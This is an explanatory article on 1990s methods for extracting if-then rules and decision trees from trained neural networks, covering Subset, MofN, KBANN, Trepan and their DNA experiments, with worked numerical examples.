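# Rule extraction from neural networks in the 1990s: searching for rules and learning decision trees from a network's answers

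## What it means to extract rules from a neural network

Rule extraction means producing a readable description of a trained neural network, such as a list of if-then rules or a decision tree, that closely matches the network's predictions. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the work back to the end of the 1980s, when Stephen Gallant built "connectionist expert systems", programs that used a neural network in place of an expert system's hand-written knowledge base. Gallant added a routine that turned parts of a simple network into rules so that the system could explain its conclusions. Over the next decade, other researchers applied the idea to networks not designed to be explained. They were responding to the complaint, described in Baron's (1994) early survey *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, that networks were "black boxes", unable to show how a given input led to a given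 output.

### A network of the period

Most of these networks learned from tables. Each row was an example, such as a patient. Each column was a feature, except for one that held the class to predict. The network had a layer of input units, usually one layer of hidden units, and one or more output units. A numerical feature took one input unit, and a feature with n possible values took n.

A unit is an artificial neuron. It multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. A common choice was the logistic function,

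activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)),

an S-shaped curve (a "sigmoid") that squashes any total into the range from 0 to 1. Training usually meant backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error on the training examples and then adjusts the weights to reduce it. The results could be very small. Baron describes a network by Gorman and Sejnowski that told the sonar echo of a rock from that of a metal cylinder, and the version they settled on had three hidden units.

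Everything such a network has learned is in its weights and biases, but these are hard to interpret. Mark Craven gave several reasons in his doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996). Typical networks had hundreds or thousands of parameters, and even one with 50 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output has 521. The hidden units are a greater difficulty than the number of parameters because they let features interact. For example, a network can learn to respond when either of two symptoms is present but not when both are. No single weight then shows whether the first symptom counts for or against the diagnosis, because that depends on the second. Hidden units also tend to form distributed representations, in which a meaningful property corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units and each unit takes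 part in many such patterns.

People did sometimes interpret hidden units successfully. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on the relationships within an English and an Italian family, and found one hidden unit that separated the two nationalities and another that tracked generation. Bochereau and Bourgine studied a bridge-bidding network in which one unit's input rose with the number of points in the hand, and others counted the cards in each suit. Baron judged that the knowledge this work yielded was specific to each domain. It gave no general method, so researchers turned to rules.

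### Rules and trees

Craven gives an example small enough to work through by hand. Five true-or-false inputs, x1 to x5, connect directly to one output unit, y. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. To keep things simple the unit has a hard threshold in place of a sigmoid: y is true when the total is above zero. One rule that this network obeys is

if x1 and x2 and not x5, then y.

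When those conditions hold, the total is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. Input x3 can only raise the total and x4 has no effect, so y is true whatever their values. None of the conditions can be dropped. Without "not x5", for example, the total could fall to 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3. A rule whose conditions must all hold, like this one, is called conjunctive. Two more conjunctive rules complete the description: "if x1 and x2 and x3, then y" and "if x1 and x3 and not x5, then y".

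An m-of-n rule holds when at least m of its n conditions hold, and it can be much shorter than the equivalent conjunctive rules. Here the three conjunctive rules combine into one: y is true when x1 is true and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5} hold.

A decision tree expresses the same content as a sequence of tests. Each example starts at the root, follows the branch that matches each test's outcome, and ends at a leaf that gives the predicted class. For this network, the root would test x1. If x1 is false, the example goes straight to a leaf marked "not y". If x1 is true, the tree tests x2, x3 and, where necessary, x5. The full tree needs six tests if each test uses one input, but only two if a test can be an m-of-n expression.

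An exact description of this kind always exists when the inputs are discrete, because there are finitely many possible inputs. In the example, y is true for eight of the 32 possible inputs, so a list of those eight is an exact description. Finding a much shorter description is harder. Zhou reports a proof by Mostefa Golea that extracting rules from a trained network is in many cases NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time as the problem grows.

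If a network has sigmoid outputs, extracting rules also requires a procedure that turns activations into a class. The procedure might predict "disease" whenever the output exceeds 0.5, or choose the class whose output unit is most active. An extracted rule describes the network together with that procedure.

### Judging an extracted description

Craven defined the task as taking a trained network and its training data and producing a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". He set four criteria for extraction methods.

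- **Comprehensibility:** experts in the domain can understand the description.
- **Fidelity:** the description accurately models the network it came from.
- **Scalability:** the method still works on networks with many inputs, units and weights.
- **Generality:** the method requires no special training procedure and no particular network architecture.

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), which became the field's standard reference, gave a slightly earlier set of criteria. According to Zhou, these were fidelity, accuracy, consistency (rules from different training sessions classify test examples alike) and comprehensibility, measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. These criteria all apply to the extracted rules, while Craven's scalability and generality apply to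 the method. A method can produce excellent rules from one small network and still be neither scalable nor general.

Fidelity is the share of examples on which the extracted model and the network give the same prediction, while accuracy is the share on which a model gives the correct answer. If a network diagnoses 90 of 100 test patients correctly and a tree extracted from it gives the same diagnosis as the network for 95 of them, the tree's fidelity is 95%. Its accuracy depends on which five patients the two disagree about. When there are only two possible diagnoses, the tree is wrong wherever it disagrees with a correct network diagnosis and right wherever it disagrees with an incorrect one. The tree's accuracy is therefore 85% if the network was right about all five patients, and 95%, higher than the network's 90%, if the network was wrong about all five.

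Many researchers reported extracted rules that generalised better than their networks. Zhou argued that the field treated this as a success without asking what it was trying to do. If the aim is an accurate model that people can read, the network is only a means of getting one, and the rules' fidelity to it doesn't matter. If the aim is to understand the network, the rules should reproduce its mistakes too, even if that makes them less accurate. Rules with perfect fidelity are exactly as accurate as the network, so rules that outperform it are a bad sign.

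Faithfulness, the claim that a description correctly represents the network, is broader than fidelity on a test set. In the five-input example, anybody can check all 32 combinations of inputs. A network with 50 true-or-false inputs has about 10^15 combinations, and a test set of a few hundred gives little evidence about combinations unlike the ones tested.

### Why researchers wanted rules

Researchers wanted to extract rules mainly so that people could trust the networks. Craven argued that in medical diagnosis, users want to know how a system reaches its decisions before they rely on it, and he called this use of rules validation. Towell and Shavlik made the same argument about reliability and added that without readable rules, it is hard to apply what a network has learned to a related problem. According to the 1995 survey, networks might never realise their full potential without some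 capacity for explanation.

Craven also gave narrower reasons for wanting a readable model. It might reveal a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed (discovery). It might account for the classification of a single case, even where nobody needs the whole model (explanation), or suggest better features to train on. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, thought that in some domains the symbolic version might generalise more robustly than the network.

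Rule extraction was also meant to help refine expert knowledge. Expert systems needed rules, and getting them from human experts was slow and awkward. Gallant hoped that a trained network could supply some. According to Baron, doctors judged the rules from Gallant's medical system "reasonable". But the system could produce a great many rules, not all of them pertinent, so Gallant offered it to help the engineers who built expert systems, not to replace them. Towell and Shavlik started instead with rules an expert had already written, which might be incomplete or partly wrong. They built these rules into a network, trained it on examples, and extracted the corrected rules.

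Decision-tree learners could already produce readable models straight from the data, but Craven argued that networks were sometimes worth using because of their inductive bias. Inductive bias is the tendency of every learning method to prefer some models over others, and no method's bias suits every problem. He cited comparisons from 1989 to 1991 in which networks predicted better than the common symbolic learners on some problems. For certain tasks, the symbolic learners hardly applied at all. Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards, needs a model with continuous outputs that the learner can revise after every example, and few if any symbolic methods could provide one.

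This answer applies only to problems where the network performs better. Zhou concluded that where another method is more accurate, people should use that instead. The answer also addresses only the first of Zhou's two aims. A tree trained on the original data, however good, does little to help someone understand a particular network, because its predictions need not match the network's.

### Two approaches, and the labels of 1995

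The search approach generates candidate rules and checks each one against either a single unit or the whole network. Checking a single unit means finding combinations of its incoming connections that are enough to switch it on. The search approach then chains the rules for the hidden units together with the rules for the output. Chaining depends on the binary-activation assumption, that every hidden and output unit is either fully on (near 1) or fully off (near 0), because the rules can only represent a unit as on or off. Checking against the whole network avoids the chaining but involves many more candidates. Each true-or-false feature can appear in a conjunctive rule as it stands, appear negated, or be absent, so there are 3^n possible rules for n features, which is 243 for five features and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

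The alternative is the teacher-student approach, in which the researcher gives the network many inputs, records the class it predicts for each, and trains a readable model on these pairs. Each request for a prediction is called a membership query. The labels are the network's predictions, including the wrong ones. Because the network can classify any input, the researcher can create training examples beyond the original data. Craven and Shavlik's Trepan learns a decision tree this way and does not need access to the network's weights. However, the tree is learned from a sample of queries, and the procedure does not prove that any given branch matches the network.

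The literature mostly uses other labels to classify methods. Craven called a method local if it extracts rules for each hidden and output unit and then combines them, and global if its rules describe the output classes directly in terms of the inputs. The 1995 survey had three categories. Decompositional methods extract rules unit by unit, pedagogical methods treat the network as opaque and relate its inputs to its outputs, and eclectic methods mix the two. In *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, Duch lists "translucency", the property behind this division, alongside others such as the type of rule extracted and the need for special training. *The truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) explains that the survey's scheme was meant as a basis for systematic comparison.

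Neither set of labels separates searching from learning. Thrun's method is a search method that tests candidate rules by propagating ranges of activation through the network, but Zhou, applying the survey's scheme, classes it as "pedagogical" along with Trepan. Kalaiarasi (2008) does the same in *Data Mining Using Pruned Artificial Neural Network Tree*. The table also includes LiMin Fu's 1991 search method, Towell and Shavlik's m-of-n method, and an earlier learning algorithm by Craven and Shavlik. The labels are Zhou's, except for "eclectic", which is Zilke's label for Towell and Shavlik's method.

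| Method | How it finds rules | What the rules describe | 1995 category, as later authors applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu (1991) | search | single units | decompositional |
| Towell and Shavlik (1993) | search | single units | eclectic |
| Thrun (1995) | search | whole network | pedagogical |
| Craven and Shavlik (1994) | learning | whole network | eclectic |
| Trepan (1996) | learning | whole network | pedagogical |

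"Pedagogical" is a poor fit for Thrun's method. Kalaiarasi defines pedagogical techniques as those that don't try to take the network's architecture apart, but Thrun's test works through the network layer by layer and needs its weights. The method resembles Trepan only in that its rules, like Trepan's trees, relate inputs to outputs. Craven's term "global" fits better because it refers only to what the rules describe.

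## Searching each neuron's incoming connections for rules

A single unit is easier to put into rules than a whole network, because it only adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Several researchers therefore searched for rules one unit at a time and joined the results afterwards. In *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, Fu (1991) presented KT, an algorithm that worked on networks with or without hidden units, and tested it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. Gallant also had a method of this kind. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) wrote their own version to compare with their m-of-n method. They named it Subset because it searches for subsets of a unit's incoming connections that are enough to switch the unit on. They described it as a "straw man", although they also considered subset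 algorithms the state of the art in published work.

### When a set of conditions is enough

A set of conditions is a valid rule for a unit if meeting them keeps the unit on whatever its other inputs are. Checking this takes a single sum, with each input the rule doesn't mention set to off if its weight is positive and on if its weight is negative. These settings give the lowest possible total, so if it is above zero, the total is above zero in all other cases too.

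Craven's five-input unit has weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 on x1 to x5, and a bias of −9. With no conditions, the worst case is x1, x2 and x3 off and x5 on, which gives a total of −9 − 4 = −13. Requiring x1 to be true raises this total by 6. Requiring x2 to be true raises it by 4, and so does requiring x3 to be true. Requiring x5 to be false also raises it by 4, because it removes the −4. A condition on x4 changes nothing. A rule is therefore valid exactly when its conditions together raise the total by more than 13.

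| Conditions | Worth | Lowest possible total | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −13 | no |
| x1 | 6 | −7 | no |
| x1 and x2 | 10 | −3 | no |
| x2 and x3 and not x5 | 12 | −1 | no |
| x1 and x2 and x3 | 14 | 1 | yes |
| x1 and x2 and not x5 | 14 | 1 | yes |
| x1 and x3 and not x5 | 14 | 1 | yes |

Every valid rule has to include x1, since the other conditions add up to only 12. It also needs two of the three conditions worth 4, because x1 with only one of them comes to 10. That leaves the three rules at the bottom of the table. A rule with all four conditions is also valid but redundant, because each of the shorter rules already covers that case.

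For "x1 and x2 and not x5", the free inputs are x3 and x4. They can add from 0 to 4, so the total lies between 1 and 5. The thesis mistakenly gives the most they can add as 6. Craven and Shavlik give the correct figure, 4, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*.

Fu's KT also learned disconfirming rules, which give conditions for a class being absent. The test is the same, except that it uses the best case instead of the worst. The highest total the five-input unit can reach is 6 + 4 + 4 − 9 = 5. Requiring x1 to be false lowers the total by 6, which is enough to keep the unit off. "Not x2", "not x3" and "x5" each lower it by 4, so any two of them are enough. The four resulting rules together cover the 24 inputs for which y is false.

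### Cutting down the candidates

Five inputs are few enough to test every candidate, but the 3^n possible rules for n inputs soon become too many.

The signs of the weights reduce the number of candidate rules from 3^n to 2^n. Because x2 has a positive weight, turning it on can never switch the unit off. A valid rule containing "not x2" therefore stays valid without that condition, so a search for the shortest rules can ignore "not x2". Likewise, x5 has a negative weight and only needs to appear negated. Each input is then either absent from the rule or present in its one useful form, which leaves 32 candidates for the five-input unit instead of 243. This shortcut works only for single units. In a network with hidden units, an input can raise the output along one path and lower it along another, so a search over rules for the whole network has to consider both forms.

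Another way to save work is to limit the number of conditions in a rule, as Craven reports that both Fu and Gallant did. If a rule can have at most k conditions, the number of candidates is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. For a fixed k this grows only polynomially with n. But a limit can also be disastrous. On the five-input unit, a limit of two conditions would produce no rules at all, even though the unit is on for a quarter of its possible inputs. Towell and Shavlik objected that a limit that suits one problem may not suit another, and that some problems need rules with many conditions. For one of their own problems, they calculated that even the lowest safe limit could mean considering more than 100,000 sets.

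The sizes of the weights help too. In the five-input unit, x1 has the largest weight, so once "x1" has failed as a rule by itself, no other single condition can succeed. Sethi and Yoo, in *System for converting neural network to rule-based expert system using multiple-valued logic*, describe a search that makes systematic use of this. It has three steps:

1. Make all the weights positive. For each negative weight, replace the input by its opposite and raise the threshold by the size of the weight. In the five-input unit, x5 becomes "not x5" with a weight of 4, and the threshold rises from 9 to 13.
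2. Sort the inputs by weight, largest first.
3. Go through the inputs in that order, deciding for each whether to include it in the rule. Stop as soon as the included weights reach the threshold, because further conditions would be redundant. Also stop if the included weights could not reach the threshold even with all the remaining ones added.

On the five-input unit, the search first tries including x1 and then leaving it out. Without x1, the remaining weights add up to 12, less than the required 13, so the search can discard half of the 32 candidates at once. The other half contains the three rules and three more branches that yield no rule.

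This is much better than trying everything, but the saving shrinks in importance as the number of inputs grows. According to Craven, Sethi and Yoo showed that a search ordered by weight explores a number of candidates on the order of

√(2n/π) · 2^n / n.

The bound still contains 2^n, and the rest of the expression only divides it by about √(πn/2), which is less than 9 when n is 50. The table gives the counts for units of three sizes, with the constant factor in the bound set to 1.

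| | n = 5 | n = 20 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conjunctive rules, 3^n | 243 | 3.5 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| After using the signs, 2^n | 32 | 1,048,576 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| Sethi and Yoo's bound | 11 | about 187,000 | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| Signs, and at most three conditions | 26 | 1,351 | 20,876 |

Testing 2^50 candidates at a million a second would take about 36 years, and testing the number in Sethi and Yoo's bound would take about four years. Allowing m-of-n rules makes the space even larger. Alexander and Mozer counted more than 46 billion possible expressions for a unit with 20 inputs, although the unit's weights make it unnecessary to test them all.

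No search method can avoid this growth in every case, because the complete list of rules can itself be very long. Suppose a unit has 20 inputs with equal positive weights and comes on when at least ten of them are on. Every set of ten inputs is a valid rule, and none is redundant, so the complete list has C(20, 10) = 184,756 rules. This is almost exactly Sethi and Yoo's bound for 20 inputs, and the two stay close as the number of inputs grows.

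Sethi and Yoo applied their search to trained weights in a medical example. Doctors at the time diagnosed lupus when a patient met at least four of eleven criteria, such as arthritis or a particular rash. Sethi and Yoo simulated 1,000 patients from published statistics on these criteria, half of them with the disease, and trained a single neuron on 500 of them. The search turned this neuron into 125 rules, nearly all of them combining three or four criteria. A second neuron, trained on two individual criteria and the number of criteria a patient met in each of two groups, produced only seven rules. The first list was long mostly because it had to spell out every combination, a problem that m-of-n rules address.

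### What Subset did in practice

In an earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik wrote that Subset would in the limit produce rules that reproduce the network's behaviour, but that the number of combinations made it "impossible to implement" in full. They therefore ran a version that limited the number of rules it could find rather than the number of conditions in each rule.

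Towell and Shavlik's program treats positive and negative weights separately. For each unit, it first finds sets of positively weighted connections with more than enough total weight to overcome the bias. For each such set, it then looks for the smallest sets of negatively weighted connections that would switch the unit off. The finished rule requires the whole positive set to be on and none of the negative sets to be fully on.

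In the five-input unit, three positive sets overcome the bias of −9: {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, which each add up to 10, and {x1, x2, x3}, which adds up to 14. Turning on x5 cancels the first two, so their rules need the condition "not x5". It doesn't cancel the third, which overcomes the bias by 5. This gives the same three rules as before.

The caps apply to both stages. If the program could keep only two positive sets here, it might keep {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} and miss {x1, x2, x3}. The rules would then be wrong whenever x1, x2, x3 and x5 are all true. The unit's total is 1, so it is on, but both remaining rules require x5 to be false. A cap on the negative sets causes the opposite error, because a rule missing one of its exceptions can apply when the unit is off.

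Towell and Shavlik thought that errors of both kinds came mostly from connections with low weights. Each of these has too little effect to appear in the rules, but together they can move the neuron's total input across its threshold. For their two DNA problems, they chose caps that gave about 300 rules per problem, and the rules were still significantly less accurate than the networks. Reproducing the networks more accurately would generally have taken many more rules.

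### From rules for units to rules for the network

After the search, the rules for the output unit refer to hidden units, and the rules for the hidden units refer to inputs. Chaining them means replacing each hidden unit in the output's rules by the conditions that switch it on. Craven illustrates this with a network whose output y is on if any of three hidden units is on:

- h1 is on if x1 and x2 are true.
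- h2 is on if x2, x3 and x4 are true.
- h3 is on if x5 is true.

Substituting these gives a description in terms of the inputs alone: y is on if x1 and x2 are true, or if x2, x3 and x4 are true, or if x5 is true.

Here the substitution doesn't lengthen the list of rules, because the output needs only one hidden unit to be on and each hidden unit has only one rule. But if the output needs three hidden units to be on together, and each has three rules, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations to write out, apart from any that are redundant or contradictory. If the output needs a hidden unit to be off, the substitution has to use that unit's disconfirming rules.

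Sethi and Yoo completed the chaining for a network that separated two classes of computer use at the University of London, using the same 49 examples for training and testing. This produced four conditions for each class, and the rules classified the examples as well as the network did. But training could change the weights of only the three neurons in the first layer. The designers had fixed the second layer to compute logical "and" and the third to compute logical "or", so much of the network was already in the form of rules.

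The rules can also keep the hidden units as intermediate terms. This makes the rules shorter, but it helps a reader only if the terms mean something. Towell and Shavlik could name the hidden units because they built their networks from an expert's rules, assigning each rule's conclusion to a unit. They had to assume that training did not change what the units stood for. Hidden units in a network trained from scratch have no such names.

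### Units that are neither fully on nor fully off

The search depends on the assumption that each unit's activation is 0 or 1. This is true of the inputs in these examples, so the validity test for a hidden unit is exact. The test for an output unit is exact only if the hidden units that feed into it are also 0 or 1, but a logistic unit can take any value in between. If a hidden unit's activation is 0.6, a connection from it with a weight of 6 contributes 3.6, not 6.

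Consider two hidden units that each have a weight of 6 into an output unit with a bias of −5. If either one is fully on, the total is at least 6 − 5 = 1, so the search extracts the rule "if h1 or h2, then y". Now suppose that some input puts both hidden units at 0.45. The output's total is

6 × 0.45 + 6 × 0.45 − 5 = 0.4,

and its activation is about 0.6, so the network counts y as true. For the rules, however, 0.45 is below one half, so both hidden units are off, and y is false.

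The rule can also make y true when the network's answer is false. If h1 is at 0.6 and h2 is at 0, the rule makes y true because h1 counts as on, but the actual total is 3.6 − 5 = −1.4, so the network's answer is false. A better search would not fix either error, because "if h1 or h2, then y" is the correct rule for units that are always at 0 or 1. The output is true when the two activations add up to more than about 0.83, and a rule that treats each one as simply on or off cannot express that.

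Towell and Shavlik did not consider the assumption very restrictive, because a small change to the logistic function makes units behave almost like switches. The change is to multiply the total by a number s before applying the function, which makes the curve steeper. If the five-input unit were a logistic hidden unit, some inputs would give it a total of 1 and an activation of only 0.73. With s = 5, the same total would give an activation of 0.99.

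Steepening the curve after training changes the network, though. In the example with two hidden units, an activation of 0.45 corresponds to a total of about −0.2. Multiplying that total by 5 lowers each activation to about 0.27, and the output's total falls to about −1.8. The rule that y is false now matches the network's output, but only because that output has changed. Training with a steep curve from the start avoids this, and Craven reports that Fu used steep sigmoids, but the method then applies only to networks trained that way.

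Researchers disagreed about how often the assumption held without such measures. Sethi and Yoo wrote that neurons often take on extreme values by the end of training, and Towell and Shavlik said that examining their trained networks had confirmed the assumption. But Craven wrote that hidden units in trained networks often use graded activations. These statements could all be true. Towell and Shavlik built their networks from rules, so it is unsurprising that the units still behaved like rules after training, and their finding is little evidence about networks that start from random weights.

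A logistic unit's activation exceeds 0.5 exactly when its total is above zero. If that threshold decides the class, a single output unit that receives only 0s and 1s can therefore be replaced by a switch without changing the class. This is presumably why the lupus rules did so well. When Sethi and Yoo classified the test patients with the 125 rules, they found no errors beyond those of the neuron itself, which misclassified 4.5% of the patients. The result shows that the search worked on that neuron, but it doesn't show whether rules can be chained through hidden units.

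Craven pointed out that treating output units as on or off is often a poor approximation when a network chooses among more than two classes by picking the one whose unit is most active, because this decision involves no threshold. If three output units have activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the network predicts the second class, but rules that count all three as off predict none. If two units have activations of 0.9 and 0.7, rules that count both as on predict both classes.

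### Larger networks, longer descriptions

Even when every unit does behave like a switch, the length of a unit-by-unit description depends on the size of the network. Craven observed that the rule sets from such methods tend to grow as networks get larger, even though a larger network may not have learned anything more complex.

For example, suppose a network has one hidden unit h, with the same three rules as the five-input unit, connected to the output y with a weight of 6 and a bias of −3. The output is on when h is on, so four rules describe the network: the three for h, and "if h, then y". If ten exact copies of h replace it, each connected to the output with a weight of 0.6, the copies always have the same activation as each other. The output therefore receives the same total as before for every input, and the two networks compute the same function.

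However, the search must now describe ten hidden units, which take three rules each, or 30 in all, and an output unit with ten incoming connections. With five copies on, the output unit's total is 5 × 0.6 − 3 = 0, which is not quite enough, and with six it is 0.6, which is. Every set of six copies therefore needs its own rule, and there are 210 such sets. The description has grown from four rules to 240. Many of the new rules cover impossible cases, in which some copies are on and others are off. A search that examines one unit at a time cannot discard these rules, because nothing in the output unit's own weights excludes those cases.

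Substituting the hidden units' rules and removing every redundancy would bring the description back to three rules about the inputs, but only after working through about 153,000 conjunctions. Each of the 210 rules contains six hidden units with three rules apiece, so it expands into 3^6 = 729 conjunctions.

Trained networks seldom contain exact copies of hidden units, but Craven noted that they often use many hidden units to represent fewer features. The rules for individual units then do not correspond to the features the network has learned. He added that very large networks sometimes predict best, so choosing a network for its accuracy may well produce too many rules to read.

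## M-of-n rules and networks trained to be easy to read

Many of the rule lists from a unit-by-unit search are long only because a conjunctive rule cannot express a count. The unit with 20 equal weights that turns on when at least ten inputs are on needs 184,756 conjunctive rules, but one m-of-n rule, "at least 10 of the 20", describes it exactly. The doctors' test for lupus, at least four of eleven criteria, would take 330 conjunctive rules. In the network with ten copies of one hidden unit, the output's 210 rules become "at least 6 of {h1, …, h10}".

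Towell and Shavlik noticed this pattern in the rules they got from Subset. For instance, three of the rules for one DNA problem amounted to "2 of 3". So they wrote MofN, an algorithm that looks for m-of-n rules directly.

### The six steps of MofN

If several connections into a unit have about the same weight, it doesn't matter which of them are on, only how many. MofN makes the weights fit this description and then reads off the rules. It has six steps:

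1. **Cluster.** For each hidden and output unit, start with every incoming weight in its own cluster. Merge the two closest clusters, and repeat until no two are closer than 0.25.
2. **Average.** Replace each weight by the average for its cluster.
3. **Eliminate.** Drop any cluster that makes no difference to whether the unit comes on. One test uses arithmetic alone and asks whether the cluster could ever change the outcome. The other sets the cluster's contribution to zero for each training example in turn, and drops the cluster if the unit never switches.
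4. **Optimise the biases.** Freeze the weights and retrain only the biases, using a steeper logistic function so that units act almost like switches.
5. **Extract.** Write each unit as a weighted sum that has to exceed a threshold.
6. **Simplify.** Turn each sum into m-of-n rules, unless that would take more than five of them.

Towell and Shavlik illustrate the steps with a unit that has seven inputs, A to G, and turns on when its total exceeds 10.9. Three inputs (A, C and F) have weights of about 6, and the other four have weights of about 1. Clustering and averaging change these weights to 6.1 and 1.1. The four inputs with small weights add at most 4.4. The total is therefore at most 10.5 when one of A, C and F is on, which is too low, and at least 12.2 when two are on. Since the other four inputs never affect the result, the algorithm drops them, leaving the rule "at least 2 of {A, C,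 F}".

The five-input unit from the earlier examples has weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. According to Craven, the clustering compares the sizes of the weights and ignores their signs, so the clusters are {x1}, {x2, x3, x5} and {x4}. The last has a weight of 0 and drops out. Replacing x5 by "not x5" raises the threshold from 9 to 13, as before, and the unit is on when

6 × (1 if x1 is true, otherwise 0) + 4 × (number true among x2, x3 and not x5) > 13.

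This happens exactly when x1 is true and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5} hold, so one rule can replace the three conjunctive rules. Finding it requires checking only eight cases, because x1 is either true or false and zero, one, two or three of the other conditions hold.

Sometimes the last step produces several rules. Suppose a unit has a threshold of 10, four inputs with a weight of 5.1 and three with a weight of 3.5. This unit needs three rules, because two of the heavier inputs exceed the threshold (10.2), as do one heavier and two lighter inputs (12.1), or all three lighter inputs (10.5).

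Towell and Shavlik estimated that MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections into a unit, while Subset's grows exponentially. However, MofN alters the network before extracting rules from it. Suppose two inputs have weights of 3.1 and 2.9 and the threshold is 3.05. The first input can switch the unit on by itself, but after averaging, both weights are 3.0 and neither input can. Retraining the bias could lower the threshold, but then either input would be enough, which still doesn't match the original unit. The elimination step can also cause errors, because it removes clusters that matter only for inputs unlike any in the training data.

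### Networks that start out as rules

MofN works well only if the weights fall into a few clusters, and ordinary backpropagation does not make them do so. Towell and Shavlik first applied it to networks in which the clusters existed before training. They built these networks with KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks), their method for translating an expert's rules into units and weights.

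For the rule "if I and J, then C", KBANN creates a unit C with heavy connections from I and J. Craven gives the starting weights as about 4 for a condition that must be true, about −4 for one that must be false, and near 0 for everything else. With two weights of 4 and a threshold between 4 and 8, unit C turns on only when I and J are both on. If several rules have the same conclusion, each gets its own unit, and a further unit turns on when any of them does. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules. The near-zero connections let training add evidence that the expert left out.

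Training then changes the weights, but Craven reports that they stay fairly well clustered. Networks with random starting weights lack this advantage, and Towell reported in his 1991 thesis that MofN did not extract small sets of accurate rules from them.

### The DNA experiments

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems in molecular biology. Both used DNA sequences, which are strings of the nucleotides A, G, T and C. One task was to recognise promoters, short sequences where an enzyme binds to start gene expression. The other was to recognise splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps when making a protein and the parts it cuts out. Each splice-junction example was one of two kinds of boundary or neither.

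Each nucleotide took four input units, so the promoter network had 228 inputs, with about 3,000 connections. The starting rules came from the biological literature and were far too strict. The promoter rules classified all 106 examples as non-promoters, which was correct for exactly half of them. The 21 splice-junction rules found only 40% of one kind of boundary and 3% of the other.

Towell and Shavlik compared MofN with Subset and with three programs that don't use networks. EITHER edits an expert's rules until they fit the training examples. C4.5 learns decision trees from the examples alone and converts them into rules. LINUS gives C4.5 extra features that record which of the expert's conclusions hold for each example. Towell and Shavlik tested every method except EITHER with ten repetitions of tenfold cross-validation, which divides the examples into ten parts and tests a model on each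 part after training it on the other nine. EITHER's figures came from its developer's thesis, and the program could not handle the splice-junction rules because some of them contained "not".

They published the error rates as bar charts and gave significance tests in the text. On promoters, MofN's rules were significantly more accurate than those from all four other methods, and not significantly different in accuracy from the networks. On splice junctions, the networks, MofN, C4.5 and LINUS did not differ significantly, and Subset was much worse. Extracting rules from a network therefore gave more accurate rules than learning them directly on only one of the two problems.

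The table gives the size of each problem, the size of Subset's rule sets, and the fidelity of both extraction methods. Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on the training examples.

| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples used | 106 | 1,000 of 3,190 |
| Nucleotides per example | 57 | 60 |
| Accuracy of the starting rules | 50% | 61% |
| Subset's rules | 322 | 364 |
| Conditions in Subset's rules | 1,582 | 1,072 |
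| Subset's fidelity | 87% | 86% |
| – where the network was right | 90% | 87% |
| – where the network was wrong | 24% | 38% |
| MofN's fidelity | 99% | 93% |
| – where the network was right | 98% | 95% |
| – where the network was wrong | 10% | 31% |

(The 99% is slightly too high to fit with the two figures below it, since an overall rate has to lie between its parts. Rounding or different ways of averaging over the runs may explain this.)

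MofN's rule sets were much smaller than Subset's. They had fewer rules than the experts' original sets and about as many conditions, although Towell and Shavlik counted them before the simplification step, which can add rules. MofN extracted nine rules from one promoter network. The top rule required two binding sites, and four rules described each site. The rules left out the experts' conditions on the twist of the DNA molecule. EITHER also dropped them, which suggests that the conditions were of little use for this task.

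Three of the eight rules for the binding sites were simple enough to state without weights. One required at least three of five named nucleotides. The other five rules were weighted sums. One added 3.8 for each nucleotide that matched a first pattern and 3.0 for each that matched a second, subtracted 3.0 for each that matched a third, and required a total above 10. Such a rule is a small artificial neuron written as text. Towell and Shavlik admitted that the rules were "somewhat murky", but thought them far easier to understand than 3,000 connections, and noted that biologists already used a similar notation.

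They also warned that both problems might favour their method. A promoter works when enough chemical bonds form between the DNA and the enzyme, and it may not matter which ones, so an m-of-n rule suits the biology. The starting rules in both problems were also too strict, and KBANN seemed to do slightly better with such rules.

### Rules that correct the network

The lowest figures in the table are for the examples the networks got wrong. MofN's promoter rules reproduced only 10% of these mistakes. This barely lowers the overall fidelity, because the networks made few mistakes on their training examples.

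In Towell and Shavlik's first tests, the rules classified new examples better than the networks did. They attributed this to overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its training examples. Dropping the weak connections removes many of these features. When they changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting, the networks improved while the rules stayed about the same, and the rules lost their advantage on promoters.

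An experiment on artificial data shows the same effect more clearly. The MONKS problems are classification tasks with 432 possible examples and known correct rules. In one of them, an example belongs to the class if exactly two of six properties hold. This can be written as 15 conjunctive rules with six conditions each, or as the single rule "at least 2 of the six, and not at least 3". Towell and Shavlik built networks from deliberately damaged versions of the correct rules. They then enlarged the training set until the network, MofN's rules and Subset's rules could each classify all 432 examples correctly.

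In seven of the 20 damaged versions, the networks could not learn even their training examples, so Towell and Shavlik left these out of the comparison. In 12 of the other 13, MofN's rules became perfect with fewer training examples than the network needed. Subset was much less reliable, and in one case it never produced correct rules, although the network had learned the task from half of the examples.

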